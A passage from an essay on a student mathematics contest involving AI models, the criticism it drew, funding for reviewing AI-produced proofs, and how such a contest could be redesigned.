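The blog's hosts asked for gut feelings, and people wrote within about three days of the release, so their comments are poor evidence of what mathematicians as a whole believed. But they show that the letter's signatories held different views. Sauer's position is compatible with a contest in which students try out new ways of doing mathematics, while Wilton's complaint about unexplained papers applies almost unchanged to the original Mathathon.

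By October 16, OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The number of manuscripts can't be compared directly with the number of results, since one problem can have several proofs. Three withdrawals in ten days are also a poor measure of the number of errors, because specialists had not had time to read most of the papers.

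On October 15, the Simons Foundation (2026), a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are its partners, and OpenAI pledged $5 million. EconoTimes reports that the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. This addresses the open letter's complaint about unpaid checking more directly than any known change to the Mathathon.

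The total includes resources as well as cash. If the partners spent all of it on the 719 manuscripts, each would get about $20,900, close to the $20,000 in credits planned for each Mathathon team. That might pay one expert to work on a manuscript for a few months, or cover much less time if the argument needed several specialists. Within five weeks of the open letter, both of the contest's main sponsors had agreed to support proof checking on a larger scale than they had planned to support the students' work.

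### What could a weekend still add?

The organizers' headline offer, to solve an open problem in 40 hours, was striking on September 1. By October 6, OpenAI had shown that its model could often do this with very little human guidance, so one more AI-generated proof was worth less as a demonstration. A contest that repeated the exercise would mainly have added to the papers waiting to be read.

Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, thought the release marked the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart. He stressed that mathematicians also have to understand a subject well enough to judge which conjectures are good. A contest could have tested this, for example by having teams propose new questions and defend them before experts, with a model to help them test examples. Judges would have found it harder to agree on winners, because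 it often takes years to see the value of a good conjecture.

Each Mathathon team could also have taken one of the newly released proofs and spent the weekend writing a clearer account, finding missing citations or looking for errors. Forty hours would be too short for many of the papers, but partial progress would still help the next reader, which is rarely true of a partial proof by a model. The planned oral defense would have suited this task well, because the judges could have asked about a text that everyone had in front of them.

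A contest with a fixed budget could have supplied the information that Wilton found missing. Suppose specialists had drawn up a list of problems beforehand, each of a hundred teams had made one recorded attempt at a problem from the list, and ten had succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent would give an estimated success rate of between 6% and 17%. That range is wide, but no estimate is possible when companies publish only their successes. For this to work, the organizers would have had to publish every failure, which the original plan did not require.

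Some problems also remained difficult for AI. In November Kakaes covered the race to find elliptic curves of high rank under a headline about "AI's current limits". Elliptic curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points from which one can generate infinitely many solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Such a search would suit a contest, because a computer can check a proposed set of starting points much faster than people can check a long proof.

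The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November had a different lesson for the organizers: skilled people could still contribute more than a simple prompt. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge reached the proof through repeated exchanges with Claude, and his own expertise played a major part. But Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. He admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

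At the Mathathon, a team in his position would have had a correct proof but might still have done badly in the oral defense. The organizers had planned in September to reward understanding as well as results, and that part of their design held up better than the invitation to solve an open problem.

Henry Bradford, who also wrote to Proofs and Prompts, was most worried about the next generation. It takes years of effort to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and he feared bright young people might no longer have a reason to make it. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic path by which a young scholar could become established. The organizers and the letter's signatories had both claimed to be acting for these students. A weekend contest could at most have given the students some practice in explaining a proof they had not found themselves.
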